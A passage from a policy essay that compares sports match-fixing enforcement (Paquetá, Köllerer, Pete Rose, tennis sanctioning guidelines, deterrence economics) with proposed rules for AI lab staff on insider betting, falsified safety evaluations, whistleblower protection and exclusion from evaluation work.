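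The analysts' most striking figure was 0.61 percent, their estimate of the chance that Paquetá would be booked in all four of any four matches picked at random. It is tempting to read this as a 0.61 percent chance that he was innocent. But the chance of guilt also depends on how likely a fix seemed before anyone looked at the bookings:

odds of guilt afterwards = odds of guilt before × (chance of four bookings if guilty / chance if innocent).

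Suppose a fix would certainly have produced all four bookings. If the chance of a fix seemed to be 1 in 500 beforehand, the odds afterwards are (1/499) × (1/0.0061) ≈ 0.33, or a probability of about 25 percent. If it seemed to be 1 in 50, the probability afterwards is about 77 percent. Whether he is convicted on the same bookings would therefore depend on how likely a fix seemed beforehand.

The commission did no such calculation, but it considered how unlikely a fix was to begin with. Paquetá was very well paid, had little interest in gambling and was close to a transfer to Manchester City before the last of the four matches. The commission thought it more likely that the bets came from "hot tips" or supposed inside information circulating in Brazil.

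The FA announced in September 2025 that it would not appeal, just over two years after it first contacted Paquetá. By then the transfer, likely worth £85 million, had fallen through. The Lethbridge Herald (2025) reports that the commission considered his legal fees and the effect on his mental health when it decided the penalty for two lesser charges.

Those charges were for refusing to answer questions. Paquetá had answered "no comment" on legal advice, because the FA would not tell him beforehand who had placed the bets. The commission found him in breach, reasoning that the FA has no statutory powers and relies on its contract with players to get answers. But it refused to treat his silence as a sign of guilt. It was also surprised that the FA, again on legal advice, had declined to repeat its questions when he later offered to answer them. Sport Resolutions' *The Football Association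 v Lucas Paqueta* reports that Paquetá received a reprimand and a warning, and that the FA had to pay 90 percent of the commission's costs.

The evidence probably mattered more than the standard of proof, since UEFA won under the stricter standard and the FA lost under the more lenient one. UEFA had a pattern across dozens of matches and had to prove only that the club was involved, whereas the FA had to prove one player's intent from four bookings, each of which had a plausible innocent explanation.

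A case about weak elicitation would look more like Paquetá's, because investigators may not be able to tell from the logs of a poor test whether the tester meant it to be poor. They could at least avoid the bias that Paquetá's witnesses described by giving outside reviewers the logs of the suspect test mixed with those of several ordinary ones, without saying which test had attracted bets. If the reviewers picked out the suspect test, that would be evidence beyond the betting data.

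### The same procedure at an AI lab

Suppose Kalshi tells a lab that, an hour after a safety meeting, someone bet heavily against a model's launch, and that the account may belong to a tester's brother. The lab can search the tester's work laptop and check which files she opened. It would have more trouble getting her private phone or her brother's bank statements. California law limits employers' access to employees' personal social media, but lets them ask for relevant material when investigating misconduct.

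But a lab doesn't need to prove much to dismiss her. Most private employees in California work "at will", meaning the employer can dismiss them without giving a reason, as long as the real reason isn't illegal. In Britain, an employee with two years' service can generally challenge an unfair dismissal before a tribunal. A contractor may have no such right in either place. So although the lab has weaker powers to collect evidence than the ITIA, it can often punish someone more easily without evidence. If she is innocent, there is no tribunal shared by the labs that can clear her name with the others.

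Copying the tennis waiver into employment contracts would be a poor solution. A professional tennis player who objects to the ITIA's powers has almost nowhere else to play, so the consent is partly a formality. The European Court of Human Rights recognised this problem in 2018 in a case brought by the speed skater Claudia Pechstein. She had to accept CAS arbitration in order to compete, so the court held that the proceedings must meet fair-trial standards. It found that they fell short because CAS refused her a public hearing. European data protection authorities similarly doubt that employees can freely consent to their employer's demands for personal data.

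A fair system for AI labs would need narrower investigative powers. Staff should know before they sign what investigators may ask for, such as trading records, related payments and messages about a particular contract. An outside examiner could search a phone for agreed terms and pass on only the messages that contain them. Someone would also have to check the examiner's work. In Paquetá's case, the FA Independent Regulatory Commission noted that the FA's phone experts had searched his data outside the agreed dates.

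Self-incrimination needs a separate rule. The commission decided that Paquetá had not really invoked the right to silence, because he had offered to answer once he saw the evidence. A lab employee suspected of insider trading may face criminal charges as well as discipline at work. If the investigators can pass on her answers, as the ITIA can, she should be able to postpone the interview without risking a penalty for not answering.

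The people who judge the case should not work for the lab or own shares in it or its competitors. Labs could jointly fund a panel of employment lawyers and evaluation experts appointed by an outside board. The accused employee should see the evidence in time to answer it and be able to appeal to people who did not judge the original case. While the case is open, the lab could keep paying her but remove her access to unreleased results, which would protect the tests without taking away her income if she is innocent.

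The balance of probabilities would be enough for a simple breach of a betting ban, where the main evidence is a trading record and the usual penalty is modest. Comfortable satisfaction would be fairer for a charge of deliberately altering a safety evaluation, because the charge depends on intent and could end a career.

### The danger to people who report safety problems

Rules against passing on inside information create a serious risk of punishing whistleblowers at AI labs. Someone who tells an outsider about a failed safety test may be helping a bettor or warning about a dangerous model.

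OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers in the autumn of 2026 shows how hard such a case can be to judge from outside. Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Fires Three Researchers Over Alleged Sharing of Sensitive Information* (2026) reported on 2 October that some of the material allegedly shared may have gone to an outside AI safety organisation. No one has publicly suggested that anyone bet on it.

OpenAI said an investigation had found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information", according to *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Chan, 2026). The company called this a breach of trust and said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

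The researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, dispute this. Korbak said OpenAI told him he was dismissed for how he had communicated with METR, which the company had brought in to investigate a security incident. He said talking to METR was his job. Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep AI systems monitorable. According to the researchers' letter, he took care to remove sensitive details before sharing material. Balesni believes OpenAI dismissed them for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests.

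OpenAI has not published the documents in question or explained exactly which rules it says the researchers broke, so outsiders can't tell whose account is right. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct* (2026) reports that the researchers addressed their letter to three of OpenAI's oversight and advisory groups. The researchers wrote that the company's communications about the dismissals had made former colleagues "afraid to speak".

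Earlier in the year, OpenAI had dismissed an employee for using confidential information to bet on prediction markets. If an industry code had a single offence of misusing confidential information, that employee and the three researchers could face the same charge and perhaps the same lifetime exclusion, which would give safety staff good reason to say nothing.

The tennis rule on tips is narrower, because an offence requires a reward or a bet that the source should have foreseen. On the known facts, the OpenAI researchers would not have broken it. But the ITIA doesn't have to prove a corrupt motive. Its power to demand phones would also worry a whistleblower, even under a narrow offence, because a search for betting messages could turn up her conversations with a regulator or a journalist.

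### What whistleblower laws protect

Existing laws would protect some reports about AI safety, but they are mostly written for reports to governments or within the company.

| Law | Who can use it | Who may receive the report |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Employees responsible for assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents | The state attorney general, federal authorities, and managers or certain colleagues who can act on it |
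| EU Whistleblower Directive | Employees, contractors, job applicants and shareholders, among others | Internal channels and public authorities, or the public in limited circumstances |
| US Sarbanes-Oxley Act | Employees of public companies, and of their contractors, who report suspected fraud on investors | Federal agencies, Congress and supervisors |
| US Defend Trade Secrets Act | Anyone who discloses a trade secret in confidence to report a suspected crime or other violation of law | Government officials and lawyers |

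SB 53 protects an employee who reasonably believes that the developer has broken the Act or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger through a catastrophic risk. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel. If a dismissed employee shows that her report contributed to the dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence, a stricter standard than the balance of probabilities, that it would have dismissed her anyway. The Act doesn't protect contractors, or employees whose jobs have nothing to do with these risks.

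The EU directive covers more people, and since August 2026 it has applied to reports of breaches of the AI Act. A whistleblower is generally not liable for disclosing a secret if she reasonably believed that she had to disclose it to reveal a breach. If her employer dismisses her after she reports a breach, it has to prove that it did so for another reason.

US federal law has more gaps. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act could protect an Anthropic employee who says that the company misled investors about a safety test, but it doesn't cover every safety concern. As introduced by Senator Chuck Grassley in May 2025, the AI Whistleblower Protection Act would protect employees and contractors who report serious dangers from AI to federal officials, Congress or their own company, even if nobody has broken an existing law.

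None of the four laws in the table clearly protects a report made only to an independent evaluator such as METR. If the lab has hired the evaluator, the employee may have permission to talk to it, but the lab decides how far that permission extends. Korbak's dispute with OpenAI seems to be about this.

### An offence based on private gain

A safer rule would define the offence by private gain. An insider would commit it by passing on non-public information about a model, test or launch for money or another personal benefit, or by knowingly helping someone else bet. A researcher who carelessly mentions a result at a party might still break her employment contract, but she would not face an industry ban.

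The rule should also expressly exempt good-faith reports to regulators, the lab's board and outside evaluators named on a published list. The exemption should apply even if the reporter is wrong, since a tester may not know whether a worrying result is real until someone else checks it. The exemption could exclude model weights, passwords and customers' personal data unless the recipient needs them to assess the danger. Evaluators who receive reports would be subject to the same betting ban as lab staff.

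Mixed motives are harder to deal with. Suppose a tester bets $3,000 that a model will launch late and then tells the board about a real flaw in the model's safeguards. The panel should punish the bet but still protect the report, because the board needs to know about the flaw whatever she stood to gain. If she invented the flaw to win the bet, the exemption would not apply because she did not report in good faith.

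Altering a result should be an offence even if the person gains nothing from it. A manager who weakens a safety evaluation to keep a launch on schedule may earn nothing, but his false result does as much harm as it would if he had taken a bribe. Staff, like tennis players, should have to report attempts to make them alter a result, but to the independent panel as well as the lab. They should not have to report every suspicion about a colleague, as tennis players must, because most odd test results in a lab have innocent causes.

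These exemptions would apply only to the industry code, so a lab could still dismiss someone under its own confidentiality policy. To prevent this, labs would have to promise in their employment contracts not to punish exempt reports, and let the panel decide disputes about which reports qualify. In a case like OpenAI's, the panel could read the documents in private. It could uphold the dismissals if the researchers had recklessly exposed secrets, or order compensation if they had told an approved evaluator only what it needed to know.

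## Lifetime exclusion and whether it deters

Sports bodies reserve life bans for the worst offences. Their main argument is that nothing shorter would deter players. Before copying this penalty, AI labs would need to know whether that argument is right and who could enforce a ban.

### How four sports grade their bans

Under tennis's sanctioning guidelines, ITIA's *TACP* (2025), the hearing officer rates the offender's culpability and the offence's impact on the sport. Planning, leading others and repeated offences raise culpability. The officer uses the two ratings to find a starting point for the sanction and can then adjust it.

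| Impact on the sport | High culpability | Medium culpability | Lesser culpability |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Significant** (such as fixing ten or more matches) | Life | 10 years | 3 years |
| **Material** (such as fixing one or two matches) | 10 years | 3 years | 6 months |
| **Minor** (such as betting on other people's matches) | 3 years | 6 months | 3 months |

A player who refuses to cooperate normally faces the same penalty as for the offence under investigation, so destroying a phone shouldn't lead to a shorter ban. Gambling addiction can reduce the penalty only if the player did nothing worse than bet, which can bring a ban of at most three years under the 2026 rules.

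The longest bans usually go to people who fixed many matches or recruited others. Sebastian Rivera, a former player, received a life ban in 2022 for 64 offences. According to the ITIA, these offences included 12 instances of match fixing with players who admitted doing it at his request. The ITIA's *Nastja Kolar and Alexandra Riley have been banned from the sport* reports life bans for two players, one with 25 offences and the other with 15.

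Umpires who enter false scores are the closest equivalent to AI testers who falsify results. Portuguese umpire Daniel Zeferino manipulated the scores he entered in his electronic device at a tournament in 2020, guaranteeing wins for people who bet on those points. Sport Resolutions (2022) reported that he received a life ban. Flores, a Bolivian umpire, committed 31 offences, mostly of the same kind, and received 12 years. According to ITIA's *Bolivian tennis official suspended for 12 years for breaching anti-corruption rules*, the hearing officer reduced the ban from 15 years partly because Flores admitted the charges early.

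Baseball leaves less to judgement, because Rule 21 prescribes fixed penalties for betting and fixing, including the permanent ban that Tucupita Marcano received.

Cricket's international code sets bans of five years to life for fixing and up to five years for betting. The three Pakistani players who went to prison in 2011 received bans of five to ten years, partly suspended for two of them. The youngest, Mohammad Amir, was 18 when he bowled illegal deliveries on request. He later returned to the national team.

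Snooker's largest case ended in 2023 with penalties for ten Chinese players. Liang Wenbo and Li Hang, who had recruited others, were banned for life. Zhao Xintong had bet on matches and been party to another player's fixing, but had not fixed his own. He was banned for 20 months, after a reduction for admitting it early, and won the world championship in 2025. In a separate case in November 2024, a tribunal banned Mark King for five years and fined him £68,000 for match fixing, according to Sport Resolutions' *2025 Annual Report*.

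The International Olympic Committee's *Guidelines for the Sanctioning of Competition Manipulation by Sports Organisations* (2025) recommend a ban of between four years and life for an athlete in the most serious betting-related cases. They recommend only one to two years if the aim was a sporting advantage, such as an easier opponent, and nobody bet or gained financially. AI labs should not make this distinction, since a false safety result does the same harm whatever the motive.

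### The Köllerer case

The standard legal defence of life bans comes from tennis's first match-fixing case. Daniel Köllerer, an Austrian player who ranked 56th in the world in October 2009, faced five charges of inviting other players to fix matches. In ITIA's *Final Decision of the Anti-Corruption Hearing Officer* (2011), Tim Kerr found three of the charges proved. Köllerer had asked one opponent to lose to him and twice offered money to another player. Kerr did not find that any match had been fixed.

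Kerr thought Köllerer was "a foolish rather than an evil man" who had probably acted out of bravado. He would not have found any of the charges proved beyond reasonable doubt, but tennis rules required proof only on the balance of probabilities. Köllerer's lawyer argued that a life ban should require certainty and that the penalty should reflect any remaining doubt. Kerr replied that once the evidence met that standard, he had to treat the offences as facts. He imposed a life ban and a $100,000 fine.

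In March 2012 CAS, the sports tribunal in Lausanne, upheld the ban and cancelled the fine, the ITIA reported. Another panel quoted the reasoning at length later that year in CAS's *David Savic v. PTIOs* (2012), which upheld a life ban for a player who had offered to pay another player to lose the first set of a match. The argument runs as follows:

1. Tennis is unusually easy to corrupt, because a fixer has to bribe only one player instead of a team.
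2. The sport therefore has to show all its players that fixing is not worth the risk.
3. Any ban shorter than life would be too weak a deterrent.
4. A life ban is therefore proportionate, even if the attempt failed.

The panel in Köllerer's case thought a fine on top of the lifetime ban was excessive, because the ban already took away his future income from tennis. It also noted that he had limited means and that nobody had shown he profited.

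The Savic panel then weighed the ban against the player's right to work. The Swiss supreme court had struck down an indefinite football ban meant to make a player pay a debt. The panel distinguished that case because a creditor has other ways to collect a debt, while a life ban was, in its view, "the only truly effective means of purging a sport of corruption".

The third step is the weakest because it is a claim about how players behave, and the passage quoted from the Köllerer award gives no data for it. Tennis authorities don't apply it consistently either. In 2026 the ITIA announced a four-year ban and a $10,000 fine for Gyulnara Nazarova, an inactive player who had made corrupt approaches to another player in 2019. Her conduct sounds similar to Köllerer's, though the announcement gives too little detail for a close comparison.

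Giving a life ban for a failed first attempt also weakens the deterrent against further offences. The economist George Stigler pointed out in 1970 that if minor crimes carry the maximum penalty, offenders have no reason to avoid worse ones. A player who expects a life ban for one corrupt phone call faces no greater penalty for making ten.

The argument about bribing one player applies partly to AI, because one tester can spoil a safety evaluation. But a lab can have a second team repeat the evaluation, while a tennis tournament can't replay a fixed match once the player has left. If labs routinely rerun important tests, they have less need for an extreme penalty.

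In *O. v. UEFA* (2011), CAS also upheld a life ban for a football referee who didn't take part in a fix but failed to report approaches from a criminal group. The International Olympic Committee explains that CAS has reduced life bans when there was no evidence of how far the person was involved, and cites reductions to ten years for the Maltese footballer Kevin Sammut and to five for the Nigerian coach Samson Siasia.

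### Malik and Rose

Saleem Malik, a former captain of Pakistan's cricket team, received a life ban in 2000 after a judicial inquiry into match fixing. Australian players had accused him of offering them bribes to play badly. A court in Lahore overturned the ban in 2008, when he was 45 and too old to resume playing. The ruling did not fully restore his position in the sport, and in 2020 Pakistan's cricket board was still asking him to answer questions about conversations recorded in 2000.

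Baseball made Pete Rose, the major league career hits leader, permanently ineligible in 1989, while he was managing the Cincinnati Reds. UB Law Sports Forum's *The Late Pete Rose’s Removal from the MLB’s Permanent Ineligibility* (2025) explains that the ban followed allegations that he had bet on baseball while with the team. He denied this until 2004. The league refused to reinstate him in 2015, and he died in September 2024.

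In May 2025 Major League Baseball's commissioner, Rob Manfred, ruled that permanent ineligibility ends at death. Manfred (2025) wrote to the lawyer for Pete Rose's family that Rose's death was the only important fact that had changed since he refused to reinstate Rose in 2015. The ruling covers 17 dead people, including the eight White Sox players banned over the 1919 World Series, according to MLB's *Major League Baseball issues policy decision on permanent ineligibility status after death*.

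CBS Sports' *Pete Rose reinstated off MLB's permanently ineligible list* quotes Manfred's two reasons for reinstating Rose, which are that a dead man can't threaten the integrity of the game and that it is hard to think of a stronger deterrent than a penalty that "lasts a lifetime with no reprieve". The first reason is clearly right, but the second overlooks players who care how they will be remembered. Sports Illustrated notes that, after Rose's ban, the Hall of Fame barred anyone on the ineligible list. *Pete Rose, 'Shoeless' Joe Jackson among players reinstated by MLB* (Van Natta, 2025) reports that Rose and Jackson are now eligible for election. A future offender can therefore hope to be elected after death, though this is unlikely to matter much to a player with gambling debts.

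### When cheating pays

The deterrent effect of a ban depends on what the offender stands to gain, what he stands to lose and how likely he is to get caught. Let *G* be the gain if nobody detects the offence, *S* the loss if somebody does, and *p* the chance of detection. If a person who gets caught also forfeits the gain, the expected profit from cheating is

(1 − *p*) × *G* − *p* × *S*.

This is positive, so cheating pays, as long as

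*p* < *G* / (*G* + *S*).

The table applies this threshold to invented cases. The engineer's gain is about the alleged profit in the Spagnuolo case.

| Person | Gain (*G*) | Loss (*S*) | Cheating pays if the chance of detection is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low-ranked tennis player | $30,000 | $50,000 | 37.5% |
| Lab engineer in mid-career | $1.2 million | $5 million | about 19% |
| Engineer two years from retirement | $1.2 million | $1.2 million | 50% |
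| Engineer leaving next month | $1.2 million | $100,000 | about 92% |

The tennis player has little to lose because low-ranked players often spend more on travel and coaching than they win. The engineer has much more to lose in mid-career, but less as she nears retirement. A life ban also takes little from a rich employee of any age. If she already owns $20 million in shares and plans to stop working soon, she loses only a few years of pay that she doesn't need.

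A lab could better deter the engineer who is leaving next month by making her share awards repayable, as Apple's policy on prediction markets allows. If she could also lose $20 million in shares, the threshold would fall from 92 percent to about 6 percent.

The formula also shows why longer bans may achieve little. Suppose the tennis player has a 10 percent chance of getting caught. His expected profit is 0.9 × $30,000 − 0.1 × $50,000 = $22,000. To make cheating unprofitable, *S* would have to exceed $270,000, but a ban can't take away future earnings he would never have had. If the chance of getting caught rose to 40 percent, he would lose $2,000 on average under the existing penalty.

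A life ban also adds little to a long one when careers are short. A 28-year-old player who expects to retire at 35 would lose the rest of his playing career under either a seven-year ban or a life ban. The life ban mainly stops him from returning as a coach, which was one of the governing bodies' arguments against Köllerer. AI researchers can work for 40 years, so a life ban would add much more for them, although someone who has spent seven years away from the most advanced models may struggle to return anyway.

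Real offenders don't calculate this carefully. A player with gambling debts, like Jontay Porter, may think more about the next payment than the next ten years. The formula also leaves out prison, shame and honesty, which probably deter most people well before the threshold matters.

### Evidence from sport

In *Winning Isn't Everything* (2002), one of the best-known economic studies of match fixing, Mark Duggan and Steven Levitt analysed more than 32,000 Japanese sumo bouts between 1989 and 2000. A wrestler fights 15 bouts in a tournament and generally needs eight wins to avoid falling in the rankings. Duggan and Levitt compared the results of wrestlers who were one win short with the results their records against the same opponents would predict.

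Levitt later summarised the results in *Freakonomics* (2005). On the last day of a tournament, wrestlers with seven wins and seven losses won about 80 percent of their bouts against opponents with eight wins, compared with an expected 49 percent or so. When the same two men next met, the opponent won unusually often, which suggests that he was being repaid for the earlier loss.

The extra wins disappeared while the Japanese press was reporting allegations of fixing. The official penalties had not changed, so a higher risk of exposure is the more likely explanation. But the study can't separate the fear of getting caught from the fear of public shame, and the periods of press attention were not random.

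Surveys suggest that fixing continues even where life bans are available. The independent review of tennis published in 2018 surveyed more than 3,200 professional players, and 14.5 percent reported first-hand knowledge of match fixing. Many players could know about the same case, so this figure isn't the share of matches or players that were corrupt.

In 2012 FIFPro, the international footballers' union, published a survey of 3,357 players in eastern Europe. About 12 percent said that somebody had asked them to consider fixing a match, and 41 percent said that their clubs did not always pay them on time. Of the players approached, 55 percent had been paid late. Fixers may have looked for players who needed money, though the worst-run clubs may have had both problems for other reasons. ITIA's *Annual Review 2025* similarly says that economic and social factors contribute to players taking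 career-threatening risks.

The record after famous bans is mixed. The eight White Sox players lost their careers in 1921, but baseball banned another player in 1922 for offering to desert his team, and a player and a coach in 1924 over an attempted bribe. The league's 2025 list of banned people who had died includes only two who were banned after 1924, the club owner William Cox in 1943 and Pete Rose.

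The list doesn't by itself show that severe punishment worked, because it leaves out living people and those the league had already reinstated. Players' pay also rose enormously over the century, so they had more to lose and less need for a gambler's money. In November 2025, prosecutors charged two Cleveland pitchers, Emmanuel Clase and Luis Ortiz, with rigging pitches for bettors. Some of the alleged offences took place in 2025, a year after Marcano's life ban.

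Investigators have continued to find match-fixers in tennis since the Köllerer ruling, including Kolar and Riley, who committed their offences between 2015 and 2020. A count of cases doesn't show whether the ban worked, because the count also rises when investigators get better at catching fixers. Nobody knows how many players would have accepted bribes if the longest possible ban had been ten years.

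### Severity and detection

Studies outside sport can separate the two effects better. In *Monitoring Corruption* (2007), the economist Benjamin Olken described an experiment on more than 600 village road projects in Indonesia. He told a random selection of villages that government auditors would definitely check their project, while the others faced the usual chance of about 4 percent. Engineers then dug samples from the roads to estimate what the work should have cost. Making an audit certain reduced missing spending by about 8 percentage points, although the penalties were the same for everyone.

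More severe penalties can also deter. In *Does Three Strikes Deter?* (2007), Eric Helland and Alexander Tabarrok studied California's three-strikes law, under which a third conviction could bring a sentence of 25 years to life. They compared people with two qualifying convictions to people tried for two qualifying offences but convicted of only one. The threat of the longer sentence reduced arrests for serious crimes in the first group by 17 to 20 percent.

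In *Deterrence in the Twenty-First Century* (2013), a review of this research, the criminologist Daniel Nagin concluded that the certainty of getting caught deters crime more effectively than the severity of punishment. He found little evidence that lengthening already long sentences deters much more crime. Lab employees are very different from repeat offenders in California, and losing a career is different from going to prison. Still, labs would probably deter more cheating by rerunning 20 percent of their safety evaluations than by replacing a ten-year ban with a lifetime ban.

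The Indonesian result fits AI evaluations quite well, because a road and a saved set of model answers can both be checked after the work is done. The effect depends on the audit being able to catch misconduct. If a tester knows that the second team always uses the same tools for the same ten minutes, more reruns will not worry her much.

### Life bans and confession

A person who expects a life ban has little reason to confess. This is a serious problem for AI because a false safety result can remain in use until somebody corrects it. Unlike a tennis player, who can't change the result of a past match by confessing, a tester who confesses before a launch may prevent a dangerous release.

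Suppose that early confession reduces the penalty by a fraction *d*. The tester then loses (1 − *d*) × *S* for certain if she confesses, compared with an expected loss of *p* × *S* if she says nothing. Leaving aside any gain she would have to repay, confession is better for her only if

*d* > 1 − *p*.

Someone who thinks she has a 20 percent chance of getting caught would need a reduction of more than 80 percent to gain by confessing. The 25 percent reduction in tennis is enough only for someone who puts the chance of detection above 75 percent, so it mainly encourages people to admit what investigators can already prove. The ITIA guidelines allow officials to treat a lifetime ban as 30 years when they apply the reduction. A 25-year-old who received the full reduction could therefore return at 47, which would be too late to play but might matter to someone who wants to coach.

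In tennis, an offender can get a further reduction in his ban if he helps to expose somebody else. Under the ITIA rules, he must disclose everything he knows about corruption and doping, and testify if asked. The hearing officer decides the size of the reduction. This flexibility helps in unusual cases, but a frightened player can't be sure what he will get in return.

An AI code could offer a much larger and more predictable reduction in exclusion to anyone who reports her own false result before an investigation begins, repays any profit and helps correct the test. The first person to confess might receive a short exclusion instead of a long one. Some people might cheat planning to confess later if the risk increased, so the offer should end once anyone has used the false result to justify a release. A smaller reduction after that would still give her some reason to warn people.

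### Who could exclude someone from AI work

A tennis ban works because a few organisations control almost every professional tournament. Köllerer could not play or coach at any event run by the four governing bodies, or enter areas that require accreditation. A banned player who returns under false pretences receives a new ban, normally as long as the original.

Sports bans have limits too. Porter now plays in an independent league. Jack Molinas, whom the NBA suspended in 1954 for betting on his own team, later organised the fixing of college basketball games and went to prison.

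Nobody controls entry to AI work the way governing bodies control entry to sport. A researcher needs no licence to train or test a model, and a lab that dismisses her can't prevent a competitor from hiring her. Even if the largest American labs all refused to hire her, she could join a start-up, move abroad or work with models whose weights anyone can download.

If labs agreed not to hire people on a shared list, they would risk claims in the United States under the Sherman Act, the main federal antitrust law, which forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Labs compete for the same researchers, so a joint refusal to hire some of them could look like an illegal boycott.

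Silicon Valley companies have already had legal trouble over hiring agreements. In 2010 the Justice Department accused Adobe, Apple, Google, Intel, Intuit and Pixar of agreeing not to approach one another's employees, and the companies settled. Four of them later paid $415 million to settle a lawsuit by workers. Those agreements affected thousands of people who had done nothing wrong. A shared list of a few people an independent panel had found guilty of falsifying safety tests would be easier to defend, but a lab's lawyers might still advise against taking part.

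Sports leagues have won similar disputes. Molinas sued the NBA under antitrust law, and in 1961 a federal court upheld his exclusion as a reasonable way to protect the game. A court might treat AI labs less favourably, because a league needs common rules to produce a contest, whereas labs develop their products separately. Labs could also use a shared list to punish critics. OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers in 2026 shows how strongly a lab and its employees can disagree about what counts as misconduct.

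An independent panel could publish its findings and let each lab decide for itself whom to hire. This would reduce the antitrust risk as long as the labs did not promise one another to reject anyone, but a lab that badly wanted a particular engineer could ignore the panel's finding.

### Bars in finance, medicine and research

Other professions usually rely on a public authority to exclude people. US federal agencies and a securities industry body impose several kinds of bar.

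| Type of bar | Usual reason | What the person may not do | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Securities industry bar | Fraud or serious rule breaches | Work for a brokerage or, under some bars, an investment adviser | Often permanent, sometimes with a right to reapply |
| Drug application debarment | A federal felony connected with developing or approving a drug | Provide services in any capacity to a company with a drug application | Permanent for the most serious cases |
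| Clinical investigator disqualification | Repeated or deliberate rule breaches or false reports | Run trials of experimental products | Until the regulator reinstates the person |
| Research funding debarment | Invented or falsified research, or plagiarism | Receive federal research money | Often about three years |

The securities industry has a public register and authorities that can exclude people from many firms at once. When an employer acts alone, advisers who lose their jobs after misconduct often find work elsewhere in the industry. Mark Egan, Gregor Matvos and Amit Seru examined the records of about 1.2 million financial advisers from 2005 to 2015 in *The Market for Financial Adviser Misconduct* (2019). About half of the advisers with new misconduct lost their jobs, but 44 percent of those found another job in the industry within a year. Advisers with a record of misconduct were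 about five times as likely as the average adviser to commit new misconduct.

Like brokerages, AI labs that compete hard for scarce engineers have reasons to overlook a bad record, so dismissal alone would probably not keep a repeat offender out of evaluation work. Labs might be more careful than brokerages, though, and a tester who helps her employer launch a product is different from an adviser who cheats customers.

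The drug industry's rule is a better model than a hiring agreement. Congress passed it in 1992 after investigators found that generic drug makers had bribed officials and submitted false test data. A company applying for drug approval must certify that it did not use a debarred person's services in connection with the application. A company that knowingly uses a debarred person's services can face a penalty of up to $1 million. The Food and Drug Administration publishes the names of debarred people, so companies can check before hiring. The agency can also end a permanent debarment early if the person gives substantial help to investigators.

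The rule depends on a regulator that has to approve every new drug. US AI developers generally need no such approval to release a model, so they file no application that a barred tester's work could compromise. A new law could similarly require developers to certify who worked on the safety reports they publish or send to the government.

Debarment from research funding also works only if the person needs the money. The obesity researcher Eric Poehlman, who had invented data in grant applications, accepted a lifetime exclusion from US federal research funding in 2005. This was devastating for a university scientist, but it might barely affect an engineer at an investor-funded company.

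### Exclusion from evaluation roles only

The clinical investigator rule could be a model for a narrower penalty in AI. A disqualified doctor can't run trials of experimental drugs but doesn't automatically lose the right to treat patients. Similarly, a tester who falsified a safety result could be barred from evaluation work but still write ordinary software. That would let her earn a living while giving the public some protection against another false result.

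A lifetime ban would have to cover what a person does, whatever her job title. It could forbid her to choose tests, run them, grade answers, set thresholds or approve the report. If it covered only jobs on the evaluation team, a lab could move her to the launch team and let her overrule her former colleagues. The ban would also have to cover controlling which version of the model the evaluators receive.

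Government testing institutes could begin by refusing reports in which an excluded person had one of these roles. Independent evaluation organisations could publish a similar condition for their own work, but because they also compete for staff, they would need legal advice before adopting it together. These steps would not cover tests that a lab runs for itself unless a regulator required the lab to follow the same rule.

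Most exclusions could last between one and five years, since even two years is a substantial penalty in a fast-moving field. A permanent bar from evaluation work would make sense for someone who repeatedly falsified dangerous results or organised others to do so, but they should be able to ask for a review after perhaps ten years. Offenders should normally have to complete training and work under supervision before they return.

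A betting offence that did not affect a test could bring a shorter exclusion or none. If a recruiter made a small bet on a competitor's launch, the lab might take back the profit and deny the recruiter access to unreleased results for six months. If a tester bet on her own evaluation, it would be reasonable to bar her from evaluation work for a year or two, even if nobody could show that she had changed the score.

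Executives need a different penalty, because a manager who pressures testers may never work on an evaluation himself. US courts can already bar people who commit securities fraud from serving as directors or officers of public companies. This penalty could apply to an executive of a listed lab who lied to investors about a safety test. If an executive weakened a test without committing fraud, the lab's board could remove his authority over safety decisions and cancel part of his share awards. But the board would have to be willing to act against someone whose decision may have raised the share price.

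## Which bets should be offered at all

Betting bans, investigations and exclusion apply to people, but sports bodies can also get bookmakers to limit a bet or stop offering it. If nobody can bet on an event, there is no betting profit in fixing it, and the sport doesn't have to find or punish anyone.

### Low-level tennis

In January 2016 the BBC and BuzzFeed News reported that tennis had failed to act on suspected match fixing. The sport's governing bodies commissioned an independent review in response, led by the barrister Adam Lewis. Its 2018 report traced much of the corruption to betting on the lowest level of the professional game.

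Low pay was part of the problem. About 15,000 people were nominally professional players, but only about the top 250 to 350 earned enough to break even. At the smallest tournaments, the players shared $15,000 in prize money, so a player who lost in the first round might not earn enough to cover his hotel bill.

The other part was a business decision by the International Tennis Federation, which had sold live scores from these tournaments to the data company Sportradar since 2012. Umpires entered each point on a handheld device, and bookmakers used the feed to take bets on single sets and games, often in matches with hardly any spectators.

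The review advised the federation to stop selling live scores from the lowest tier. Defenders of the sales replied that people in the stands would then send out the scores themselves, and the sport would lose both the income and its oversight of the data. The governing bodies adopted another of the review's main ideas, a more independent integrity body, and the ITIA began work in 2021. But bookmakers kept taking bets on the smallest tournaments, and the ITIA's figures on suspicious matches continued to include matches from those tournaments. So tennis shows fairly well how a new supply of bets can create a corruption problem, but not whether removing the bets would have solved it.

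### Single pitches

In November 2025, prosecutors charged the Cleveland pitchers Emmanuel Clase and Luis Ortiz over bets on how fast a single pitch would be and whether it would be a ball or a strike. According to the indictment, Clase told bettors in advance what he would throw, then often threw the ball into the dirt. Prosecutors say bettors won at least $400,000 on his pitches from 2023 and about $60,000 on Ortiz's in June 2025. Ortiz allegedly received $5,000 for the first pitch he rigged. Both men pleaded not guilty.

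One wasted pitch rarely decides a game, and bad pitches are common. But a pitcher can't fully control whether a pitch counts as a ball. Prosecutors say that once in May 2025, a batter swung at a pitch Clase had meant to be a ball, so it counted as a strike and the bettors lost about $4,000.

The day after prosecutors announced the charges, Major League Baseball said that bookmakers with more than 98 percent of the US market had agreed to limit pitch-level bets to $200 and keep them out of parlays. The limit doesn't apply to illegal bookmakers, but under it a fixer who pays a pitcher $5,000 needs 25 winning $200 bets at even odds to recover the bribe. He could spread the bets over 25 accounts, but he would then need 25 people to keep quiet, and bookmakers would have 25 bets to notice.

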